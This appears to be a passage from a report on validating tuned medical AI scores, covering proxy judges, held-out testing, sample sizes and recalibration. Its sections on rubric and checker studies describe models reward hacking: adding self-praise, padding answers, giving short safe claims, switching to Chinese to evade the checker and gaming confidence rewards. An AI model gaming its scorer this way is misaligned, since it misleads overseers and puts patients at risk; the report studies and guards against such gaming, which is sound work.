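The number of wrong answers rated 0.9 has gone from 40 to 200. If the hospital lets answers with that rating skip a nurse's review, 160 more mistakes get through. Someone who watched only the ratings would see an improvement, because the average for these 800 answers rose from 0.75 to 0.90, even though their accuracy stayed at 75 percent.

Style alone can change a proxy scorer's rating. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that language-model judges are biased by wording that signals doubt, while human judges' accuracy fell only from 87.3 to 87.0 percent when answers contained hedges. A model could therefore raise its rating from a language-model judge by deleting "I'm not certain" without changing its advice.

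But the conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. If tuning had also corrected 120 of the 160 wrong answers in the group that moved up, 360 of those 400 answers would be right, and a score of 0.9 would still mean 90 percent were right. The conclusion also depends on higher ratings being easier to achieve than better answers.

### How well scorers match physicians

Automatic judges can be very accurate on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 judges for tasks such as picking out the diagnoses in a text and finding a diagnosis's position in a list. A clinician checked the results, and every judge had an F1 of at least 0.97.

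Judging whether an answer is right is harder. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language-model judges with ten physicians. The best model's agreement with the physicians, corrected for chance, was 0.694, close to the physicians' agreement with their colleagues of 0.709 on the same measure. But physicians more often declined to judge as questions got harder, while the two strongest models gave a definite verdict every time. Four of the five models that had written answers also rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did.

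Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found no systematic favouritism of that kind, but a judge's quality depended heavily on the task. They collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies and gave leading models the same scoring instructions. On real emergency department cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91 percent of the time, and physicians agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point scale, agreement with physicians was 28 percent for Claude, 30 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models' average scores for the same answers ranged from 57 to 74 percent, so a rating of 0.7 from one judge is not equivalent to 0.7 from another.

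Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), automatic graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other on the same measure. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, so a judge that recognises a complete answer may still be poor at recognising the right level of urgency. The paper recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

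Agreement on ordinary answers also doesn't show that a scorer would catch a mistake. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking answers written by the model o3, having another model insert one clinical error into each, and scoring both versions with the same rubric, a checklist of criteria for that question. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the AUC for telling the original from the altered version was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Yet clinicians who reviewed a sample of the planted errors judged, in 80 percent of their reviews, that the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

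That study is somewhat encouraging for triage, because rubric writers often anticipate under-triage and include criteria that cover it. Wrong doses and numerical cut-offs are much harder to list in advance. Adding a specific criterion for over-triage caught 86 percent of the planted cases, but developers can write criteria only for errors they anticipate.

Even a well-checked scorer may become less reliable when the answers it scores change. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) had GPT-4o and a medical model rate the accuracy of a small model's answers. The correlation between the two judges was 0.62 for one version of the small model and 0.31 for a version further tuned on a reward model. At least one judge must have become worse at rating accuracy, and their earlier agreement did not indicate that this would happen.

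### When tuning finds the scorer's mistakes

Researchers usually can't see when a model starts exploiting a scorer, because they don't know the scorer's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known flaw to their scorer. They rewarded each answer with an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. They tested four habits on each of two datasets, HealthBench and a set of general instructions.

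In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model that learned self-praise on HealthBench dropped from a score of 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

In the other two combinations, the model never exploited the flaw. Wang and colleagues suggest that it showed the rewarded habit too rarely for training to reinforce it. In the six where it did exploit the flaw, it started between training steps 68 and 478, generally later when the habit was less common among good answers. So the argument can fail at its second step if the model never produces the answers that the scorer overrates, or if training ends before it does.

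Medical scorers offer flaws that are easy to find. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a checker that favoured vague diagnoses because they match many diseases, and models that learned to append rare diseases to every case. In *MedUPS* (2026), which trains a model on uncommon cases, a judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for being correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete. The reward is

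(3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

A wrong answer that is specific and well grounded can score 6/14, or 0.43, the same as a correct answer that fails on the other three criteria. The developers chose these weights in advance and didn't test others.

Proxy scorers can also work well. *TIR-EC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2026) trained a small language model to make predictions about emergency department patients. A gradient-boosted tree, a conventional statistical model, supplied graded risk targets for part of the reward. The language model outperformed conventional models on three prediction tasks. This is the closest of these examples to triage, and it shows that a model can learn something useful from an imperfect scorer. But the comparison used F1, so if the tree overstated risk for some patients, the language model could have learned to do the same without lowering its F1 score.

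### The rubric study

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how wrongly earned credit grew during training. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. Two runs differed only in whether a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, determined which criteria each answer met.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the answers every 25 steps but did not influence training. When the training scorer had just begun to credit a criterion, the researchers counted that credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

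| | Weak scorer | Strong scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before tuning | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before tuning | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The 65 percent is a share of new credits, not all credits. By the panel's scoring, the model tuned with the weak scorer improved from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. Its answers met more of the rubric than before tuning, but far fewer criteria than its reward implied. Part of the rise to 65 percent probably occurred because real progress had ended, since wrong credits make up more of the new credits when few right ones are left to gain. Models two and four times as large showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

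The reversal also appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. After step 200, the model trained with the weak scorer lost 25 percent of its gain according to the paper's text, but 19 percent according to its table.

About a third of the wrong credits occurred when a criterion had two requirements and the scorer gave credit for meeting only one. For example, an answer might earn credit for "tells the patient to call an ambulance and explains why" without giving any explanation. The strong scorer made about one-seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions, so the two scorers seem to have the same weaknesses.

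A conventional test would hardly have predicted the difference between the two runs. Measured against medical experts' pass-or-fail labels, the average F1 across passes and fails was 76.3 for the weak scorer and 80.2 for the strong one. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, so the panel is an imperfect stand-in for physicians.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and software then calculates how probable the model would find those same answers without it:

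gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Under the weak scorer, the gap stopped improving around when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run.

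That signal can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things. When the panel judged answers using the rubric, it favoured the model tuned with the strong scorer on 86 percent of questions. When the same three judges compared answers without a rubric, they favoured the untuned model on 78 percent. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the tuned model's answers higher than the untuned model's for completeness (5.63 versus 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 versus 4.85) and overall quality (3.89 versus 4.91). About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and answers had nearly tripled in length after tuning. A rubric that lists the facts to include can still miss errors, because nobody can list every possible falsehood.

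The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The decline in overall quality was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.24 points.

### Incomplete rubrics or bad arithmetic?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the reversal on rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in a different model, Qwen3-4B, but traces much of it to how developers add up the criteria.

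A rubric for the man with chest pressure might have ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the answer tells him to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If the ambulance criterion belongs to a group of four that count only when all four are met, the same answer scores 0.6.

In the paper, the ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training with a simple sum, but a score based on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria were not used in training. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the tuned model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

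The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Making answers 42 percent shorter raised the physicians' score only to 27.1. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, and having the judge give one mark for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection, with no reward, raised it to 66.3.

So the method of adding up matters, but changing it recovered at most about 40 percent of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for the rest. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so these scores are also a proxy for physicians' own judgments of the answers.

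### Two ways a medical checker can fail

Some developers use a narrower scorer that checks each claim in an answer against medical documents. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four such checkers while training Qwen2.5-7B to search the medical literature and answer questions. A checker labels each claim as supported, neutral or contradicted. The labels count as +1, 0 and −1.5, weighted by the checker's confidence, and their average is φ. The reward is

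reward = score against a reference answer × (1 + φ) − penalty for bad format

One checker took its labels from the token probabilities of Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model. It labelled 97 to 99 percent of claims neutral, so φ was almost always zero and the checker contributed nothing to training. The argument fails here because tuning can't move towards high ratings if every answer gets the same rating. The checker was only partly at fault, because the software had cut the documents off after 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of supported claims from 0 to 36 percent.

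A checker based on GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, but the model learned to game it by giving short, safe answers. With full confidence in each label, an answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim has φ = (4 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.5, while an answer that makes a single safe claim has φ = 1. Average length fell from 394 characters to 130. The researchers added a penalty for very short answers, and the model stopped searching in 98 percent of cases. They then added a bonus for searching, and the model later began to answer in Chinese, which the English checking prompt couldn't handle. They fixed this by instructing the model to answer in English.

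Neither failure was visible in the usual accuracy test. Ji and colleagues cite an accuracy of 81.2 percent for a distilled version of Meditron on this kind of labelling. A small classifier that gave a useful mix of labels scored 84.1 percent, and that three-point difference does not suggest that one of them would be useless for training. The finding rests on a few checkers with one training run each, so it is a reason to look at the labels a checker gives during training, but it does not prove that test accuracy never matters.

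The paper also argues that a moderate signal produces better answers than a strong one, but the evidence for this is weak. Similarity to physician-written reference answers was 0.600 with the small classifier, 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 with the checker that contributed nothing. The untuned model scored 0.538, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the training.

### From answer quality to confidence

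The rubric and checker studies measured the quality of medical answers, not triage decisions or confidence scores, so applying their findings to triage confidence is an inference.

If the hospital displays the scorer's own rating, as in the invented example, a rating that rises faster than accuracy is by definition overconfident. If the confidence comes from the model itself, this conclusion also requires that the scorer affected how the model expresses or computes it.

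Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers and had reward models rate them. Reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. When two answers were identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher rating to the one with the higher stated confidence, even if people had originally rejected that answer. Tuning against an ordinary reward model generally raised accuracy but worsened both the ECE and the AUC of stated confidence. When the researchers retrained the reward model to rate rejected answers higher if their stated confidence was low, calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy. The study used small models from 2024 and general questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to clinical systems.

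A bad reward doesn't always damage calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. Despite the title, expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of multiple-choice options, while the reward acted on the model's written words. The model had also often resisted the wrong answers before training.

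Even with a perfect scorer, rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Rewarding only the confidence can lead to confidence reward hacking. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a case in which the model's answers were reduced to requests for more information, with a confidence near zero.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Using a stronger scorer has the clearest benefit. In the rubric study, it cut wrong credits to about a seventh and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench, but 15 to 21 percent of new credits were still wrong. Even a scorer that applies a rubric perfectly will reward the wrong things if the rubric is incomplete.

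In practice, scorers tend to make the same kinds of mistake, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three scorers that each wrongly credit 10 percent of bad answers would all do so for only 0.1 percent of them. Averaging also doesn't guarantee better scoring. On Buckley and colleagues' 19-point cases, three leading models combined agreed with physicians 44 percent of the time, less than Gemini alone. Disagreement between scorers is still a useful sign that a clinician should look at the answer.

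Developers can also limit tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this restored the physicians' score only when the penalty was large enough to stop the model from learning much. Ji and colleagues halved the checker's influence on the reward, which didn't solve the problem either.

How much early stopping helps depends on when the damage happens. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, it helped modestly: stopping at the peak of the warning signal lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score (out of 100), while following the training reward to the end lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. In a rerun of the other rubric experiment, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, which leaves little time to stop.

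*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes another warning method, which alters features such as format while keeping the content the same, and checks whether the rating changes. On language-model tasks, 74 percent of the alarms were correct and the method caught 79 percent of the gaming. A developer could use it to decide which answers to examine first, but at that rate it would miss about a fifth of the gaming.

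Fresh clinician labels address the problem most directly because they show whether the tuned model's answers are right. In the invented example, if clinicians graded a random 100 of the 800 answers rated 0.9, they should find about 25 errors, compared with the 10 expected if the ratings were accurate. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so even this small sample would expose the problem.

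Clinician labels can also improve the scorer. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a judge small enough for a hospital to run itself, using physician scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. On the 19-point cases, training on 93 scored answers raised its agreement with physicians from 46 to 61 percent. On the emergency department cases, raw agreement rose, but chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The researchers didn't use this judge to tune another model. If a developer did, the new model could learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors, so clinicians would have to grade its answers again.

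### Keep the tuning scorer out of validation

A scorer used for tuning cannot also validate the result. Training raises its ratings whether or not the answers improve, so a high rating afterwards doesn't show whether they did. In the invented example, the scorer's ratings would rise by 15 points on 800 answers whose accuracy hadn't changed. In the checker study, GPT-4o-mini rated 86 percent of a model's claims as supported, but that model had been tuned on GPT-4o-mini's labels.

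Choosing a different model from the same family as the training scorer isn't enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with those of a judge related to the training scorer. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. An unrelated judge can still share the problem if it uses the same rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel showed, or the same substitute label, such as cost.

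A hospital should therefore ask the vendor which models, rubrics and labels it used in tuning, and exclude all of them from the evidence that the score is accurate. To find out what a score of 0.9 means after tuning, the hospital needs patient outcomes, or clinicians who grade the tuned model's answers without seeing the ratings.

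## Held-out validation of the tuned model

Those outcomes or grades must come from *held-out data*, which are records that developers set aside before tuning starts. Developers don't use these records to train the model, pick a prompt, set a threshold or decide when to stop tuning. A model can memorise its training notes, so good results on those notes are weak evidence that it will perform well on new patients.

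### Four ways to split the records

Developers often divide records at random, with perhaps 80 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. If each record is a visit, many patients end up in both sets. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (Bala, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of emergency triage models, one of which used 359,000 visits by about 128,000 patients. If a developer split records like those by visit, and one of a patient's three visits landed in the test set, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the other two was in the tuning set. The model could then score well on the test set by recognising patients whose previous visit ended in intensive care.

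| Split | What goes into the test set | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by visit | Randomly chosen visits | The model fits this collection of records, perhaps with help from repeat patients |
| By patient | All the visits of randomly chosen patients | The score holds for new patients from the same place and period |
| Later in time | Everyone who arrives after a cut-off date | The score still held at this hospital in the following months |
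| Other hospital | Patients from a site that supplied no tuning data | The score carries over to at least one other place |

*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* uses "internal validation" for a test on the development data and "external validation" for a test on a new dataset. A vendor could use "external validation" for a test on data from another hospital or only from a later month, so buyers should ask which one the vendor means.

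A good result at one other hospital is also better evidence about ranking than about calibration. The ISARIC 4C model predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. Its developers left out eight British regions one at a time, fitting the model on the other seven and testing it on the one left out. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) used those eight results to estimate how the model would perform in a ninth region. The expected range for the AUC was narrow, from 0.746 to 0.775, but the average predicted risk could differ from the observed rate by about 25 percentage points in either direction. When the developers tested the model in London, the average error was close to zero, but the results from the other eight regions could not have guaranteed this.

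For scans, the equipment matters too. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, separate thresholds for each type of machine cut the number of AI-flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A radiology department therefore needs test images from its own scanners.

### Leakage and worn-out test sets

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model. It can come through repeat patients or through an input that staff recorded after the event. Such an input may have contributed to MEDI-AI's near-perfect AUC. Language models can also be exposed through their training text, which may include published test cases and their answers.

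Even without any of this, choosing among many versions on the same test set can inflate the reported result. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, and each resulting version recognises 80 percent of emergencies in the long run. On a test set with 50 emergencies, any single version has about a 5 percent chance of recognising 45 or more through luck. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63 percent. The developer would then choose that version and report a sensitivity of at least 90 percent, although it is no better than the other 19. Real versions tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

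The usual protection is a third set of records. Developers tune the model on the first set, choose between versions on the second, and test the chosen version once on the third. If they then change the model because of the result, they have used the third set for development, just like the second. Products do go through many rounds of testing. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system that had reached its fifth round of one kind of test by the time Moscow's health insurance system began paying for its use. Hospitals have an advantage because new patients arrive every day, and their records can replace a used test set.

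### Testing the old version against the new one

A hospital that has a suitable test set can compare the two versions in five steps:

1. Freeze the new version. Record the model, the prompt, the thresholds and the software that computes the score, and change none of them until the test is over.
2. Write down the acceptance limits before anyone sees a result.
3. Run both versions on the same cases with identical inputs. If the vendor may withdraw the old version, save its scores while it still runs.
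4. Draw both calibration curves on one plot, with the number of patients behind each part of the curve.
5. List every emergency that one version flagged and the other missed, and have clinicians read those cases.

The second step, setting acceptance limits, is the easiest to skip. For example, a department might require the ratio of observed to expected events to lie between 0.8 and 1.25, and allow sensitivity for emergencies to fall by at most five percentage points from the old version to the new one. The clinicians who will use the score should set the actual limits. The whole confidence interval for each measure should fall within its limits. Otherwise a hospital could pass almost any update by running a small test and reporting "no significant difference".

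The fifth step matters because totals can hide changes in individual cases. If an update recognises 12 emergencies that the old version missed and misses 12 that the old version caught, its sensitivity stays the same, but the 12 patients it now misses will wait with the non-emergency patients.

### How many patients a test needs

The number of patients who have the event limits most tests. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. If 5 percent of arrivals have the event, a test needs 4,000 patients to include 200 events.

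Smaller tests give less precise estimates. In the earlier example of 1,000 arrivals, 20 of the 50 patients in the high group (40 percent) went to intensive care. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 54 percent, so the result is also consistent with a true rate of 30 or 50 percent. Even if a model misses none of 300 emergencies, its true miss rate could be about 1 percent, because a model with that rate would miss none of 300 about one time in 20. Collecting 300 emergencies at a 5 percent event rate takes about 6,000 arrivals.

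*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats the 100- and 200-event rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In its method, the validator decides how narrow the confidence interval for each measure should be, calculates how many patients each interval requires, and uses the largest number. For the covid model, where 43 percent of patients got worse, an AUC interval 0.1 wide required 347 patients, and a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide required 949, including 408 with the event.

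In simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, the calibration curve varied by chance. With 949 patients, the curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of risk. With 200 events, they differed by 15 to 20 points. With only 100 patients, the observed rate for people with a predicted risk under 5 percent ranged from about 0 to 30 percent.

The measure that needs the most patients isn't always the slope. For the ratio of observed to expected events, the formula is

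standard error of ln(O:E) = √((1 − event rate) / number of events)

In the 1,000-arrival example, the event rate is 5.1 percent, and the interval around a ratio of 1 runs from 0.77 to 1.31. Narrowing that interval to about 11 percent on either side would take about 5,900 patients. Estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide would take about 2,060, based on the slope formula and the example's original scores. So when events are rare, a hospital may need most of its patients to find out whether the scores are too high or too low on average.

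Free software does these calculations. Riley and colleagues provide the package pmvalsampsize, and *powerROC* (2025) covers comparisons between the AUCs of two models. The reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI now requires authors to justify their sample size.

These methods require the validator to assume how well the model will perform, which is what the study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' 2025 method starts from a range of plausible values instead. For the covid model, the standard calculation with their inputs gave 1,056 patients, and a 90 percent chance of reaching the desired precision required 1,181. They argued for only 522, because more than doubling that number was associated with an expected gain in net benefit of just 8.8 percent. Their argument holds when the score triggers one action at one threshold. If nurses read the percentage itself, errors matter across the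 whole scale, and the larger number is safer.

When two versions of a model score the same patients, the precision of the comparison depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a tenth of emergencies, 154 emergencies are enough to measure the difference in sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Measuring it to within two points takes 960 emergencies.

A bigger test set can't remove all the uncertainty about a product that its vendor keeps refitting. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that a different sample of training patients would have produced a somewhat different model. In their case study, this variation accounted for 12 percent of the variance in the Brier score and 78 percent of the variance in the calibration slope. The ordinary confidence interval is enough for a hospital accepting one frozen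 version, but a good slope for that version is weak evidence about the slope after the next refit.

### Two versions in BreastScreen Norway

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara. Version 1.7 gave the scores from 1 to 10 in Sweden's MASAI trial. The researchers ran both versions on 117,709 examinations done at two Norwegian centres between 2009 and 2018, so they already knew the women's outcomes. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening. Another 200 were *interval cancers*, diagnosed within two years of a screening that had found no cancer.

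| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Interval cancers scored 1 to 7 | 61 | 67 |
| Screen-detected cancers per 100 scores of 10 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The case-by-case results show more movement than the totals. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 moved up to a score of 10 and 11 moved down from it. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up and 24 moved down, so the two versions disagreed on almost a quarter of them. Both radiologists had judged 20 of those 24 mammograms normal, which means that the older version's score would have been the only warning. (Some of those warnings may have been luck, since about one mammogram in ten gets a 10.)

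These counts give a gain of 6.4 percentage points for screen-detected cancers (95 percent interval 4.2 to 8.5) and a change of −0.5 points for interval cancers (about −7 to +6). If a screening programme had set a maximum loss of five points beforehand, the update would have passed for screen-detected cancers, but the result for interval cancers would have been inconclusive. "Unchanged" fairly describes the total for interval cancers, but the evidence is too weak to show that the update has no effect on them.

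Transpara's 1-to-10 score is a priority score, so the study can't show whether it is calibrated. Larsen and colleagues used the system's finer continuous score only to calculate AUCs. The cancer rate among examinations scored 10 barely changed, from 5.4 percent before the update to 5.5 percent after it. The lowest scores were less stable. Examinations scored 1 included 14 cancers out of 14,347 with the old version and 2 out of 10,563 with the new one. Those scored 2 included 1 cancer out of 5,930 with the old version and 15 out of 10,684 with the new one. The numbers of cancers are small, but a programme that treated a score of 2 as especially safe would have had to reconsider that after the update.

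Radiologists detected the 737 cancers without AI, so higher scores for them partly reflect closer agreement with radiologists. The study doesn't show whether radiologists who see the new scores would find more cancers or recall more healthy women. Among the 3,071 false alarms from ordinary reading, the share with a score of 10 rose from 25.2 to 31.4 percent. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine.

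In a 2025 comparison that Larsen and colleagues cite, British researchers ran two successive versions of another mammography product on 600 cases from PERFORMS, a standard test for the country's screening staff. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, a difference that chance could explain. This method is quicker because the correct answers for these cases are already known, so a hospital or regulator could repeat such a test within days of an update.

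Test sets with a high share of difficult and positive cases can reveal new misses, but they distort measurements of calibration. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes each PERFORMS set as 60 challenging cases with extra cancers added. Suppose a score of 10 percent is correct for a group of patients in a department where 5 percent of arrivals have the event the model predicts. In a test set where half the cases have the event, about 68 percent of cases with that score would have it, so a correct model would appear to badly underestimate risk.

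Enriching a test set with emergencies also changes the accuracy that a given triage rule scores. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89 percent accuracy on 50 written cases, 25 of which needed immediate emergency assessment. A rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have identified all 25 and scored 50 percent. Among ordinary callers, few of whom have an emergency, the same rule would almost always be wrong.

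### Subgroups and errors that cancel

Opposite errors can cancel out among patients with the same score, as they did for the older and younger patients who all scored 10 percent in the calibration example. Testing on more patients doesn't prevent this. Suppose a tuned model gives 4,000 patients a score of 5 percent.

| Arrival | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
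| By ambulance | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 1.60 |
| On foot | 3,000 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The held-out test set has the suggested 200 events. Calibration is perfect overall, but the actual risk is 8 percent for patients who arrive by ambulance and 4 percent for the others.

Each subgroup that is checked separately needs a large enough sample of its own. Reaching 200 events in each group would take 2,500 patients who came by ambulance and 5,000 who came on foot. For a group that makes up 5 percent of arrivals and has a 5 percent event rate, it would take 80,000 arrivals. Few hospitals can wait for that many, but they can pool records with other hospitals, or accept a wider confidence interval and report it with the result. They should also choose the subgroups in advance, because about one in 20 will fall outside a 95 percent interval by chance. The groups that nurses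 under-triage most often, such as patients on insulin, are an obvious place to start.

### Changing one detail in the record

A model may score two groups differently because the groups have different illnesses. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoids this problem by using each written case as its own control. It changes only non-clinical details, such as race, insurance or earlier emergency visits, and checks whether the triage level changes.

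Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested three open-source language models on real patients' emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked the models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three models picked the higher-risk patient well above chance. The researchers then added details such as substance use, psychiatric history or frequent visits.

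Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice against that patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. The results varied a lot between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

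Every such change counts as an error in this design because the researchers already knew which patient would deteriorate. The design can't show whether the detail is misleading on average. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that lowers their priority could still be well calibrated.

Comparing two wordings of the same fact would avoid that problem. The team compared neutral with stigmatising phrases, and Alexander reports that the stigmatising ones caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes. But the published examples don't quite state the same facts. One pair sets "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor would have good reason to treat those two patients differently. Part of the increase may therefore be a response to clinical information rather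 than to the stigmatising wording.

The models also chose between two patients at a time and gave no probabilities, so the study measured prioritization, not calibration. A hospital can still use the method after tuning by running the original and tuned models on its own past patients and counting how many choices change. The audit of written children's triage cases gives some hope that tuning can help. Of its ten open-source models, the one its researchers had fine-tuned themselves changed its answers least in most analyses, while larger models and models trained on medical text weren't reliably steadier. Steadiness isn't enough, though, because a model that put every child at level 3 would never change its answer.

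### What published studies report

All eight studies in Bala and colleagues' review used past records, and the review lists the lack of external validation among the main limits of the evidence. Its summary of results includes AUCs, accuracy, sensitivity and similar measures, but no calibration measures for any study. The original papers may report some that the review left out. The reviewers nevertheless rated six of the studies at low risk of bias.

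*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more testing in practice, probably because it looked for tools that hospitals were putting into use. Of 20 studies that reported an evaluation, eight included live or prospective testing and seven used only past records. This review too lists limited external validation among the persistent problems. One of the better-tested models had an AUC of 0.87 on later patients and 0.85 in real time across 12 hospitals, but all 12 belonged to the same health system, and the review notes calibration problems.

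Ashour and El-Banna estimate that the AUC of a similar model in a new setting would probably fall between 0.80 and 0.92. They also found that calibration reporting was weak, so a hospital that tunes one of these models may find no earlier calibration curve to compare with its own. The hospital would then have to draw one for the old version.

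## Recalibration and decision thresholds

If the new version ranks patients as well as the old one but its scores are too high or too low, the hospital can still adopt the update and *recalibrate* the scores, which means converting each one to a new value that matches the observed event rate, without retraining the model. Recalibration is quick and takes little computing, but it can't fix poor ranking, and thresholds chosen on the old scale may no longer be appropriate on the new one.

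### Four ways to correct a score

In the example of 1,000 arrivals, the tuned model gave three groups scores of 1, 20 and 80 percent, while 2, 10 and 40 percent of them went to intensive care. An *intercept shift* is the simplest correction. It adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) + a

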